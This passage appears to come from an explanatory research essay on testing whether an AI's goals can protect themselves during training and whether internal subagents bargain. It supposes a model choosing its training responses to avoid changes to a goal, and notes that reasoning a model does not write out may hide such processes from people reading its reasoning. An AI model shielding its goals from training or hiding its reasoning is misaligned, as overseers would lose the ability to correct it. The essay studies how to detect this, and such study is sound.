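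A forecast from starting frequencies and rewards is a more useful test than the Price equation alone, because the forecast can be wrong, while the equation holds for any change in a model's probabilities, regardless of cause. If a goal repeatedly kept more influence than the forecast predicted, something else would be protecting it. For example, the model might be choosing its responses during training to avoid changes to that goal. That would support Ngo's assumption that an AI's goals can protect themselves, although a single goal could do this without bargaining with any other.

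Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal a negotiation. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is developing methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly. To find a bargain this way, researchers would have to identify internal representations of two goals and of each goal's fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal. They would then alter one fallback and see whether the model's choice changed. If the subagents had already merged by giving each goal a fixed weight, fallbacks and unrelated choices would not affect the AI's decisions, just as they would not in an AI that had never contained subagents. The experiments would therefore have to use versions of the model saved earlier in training.
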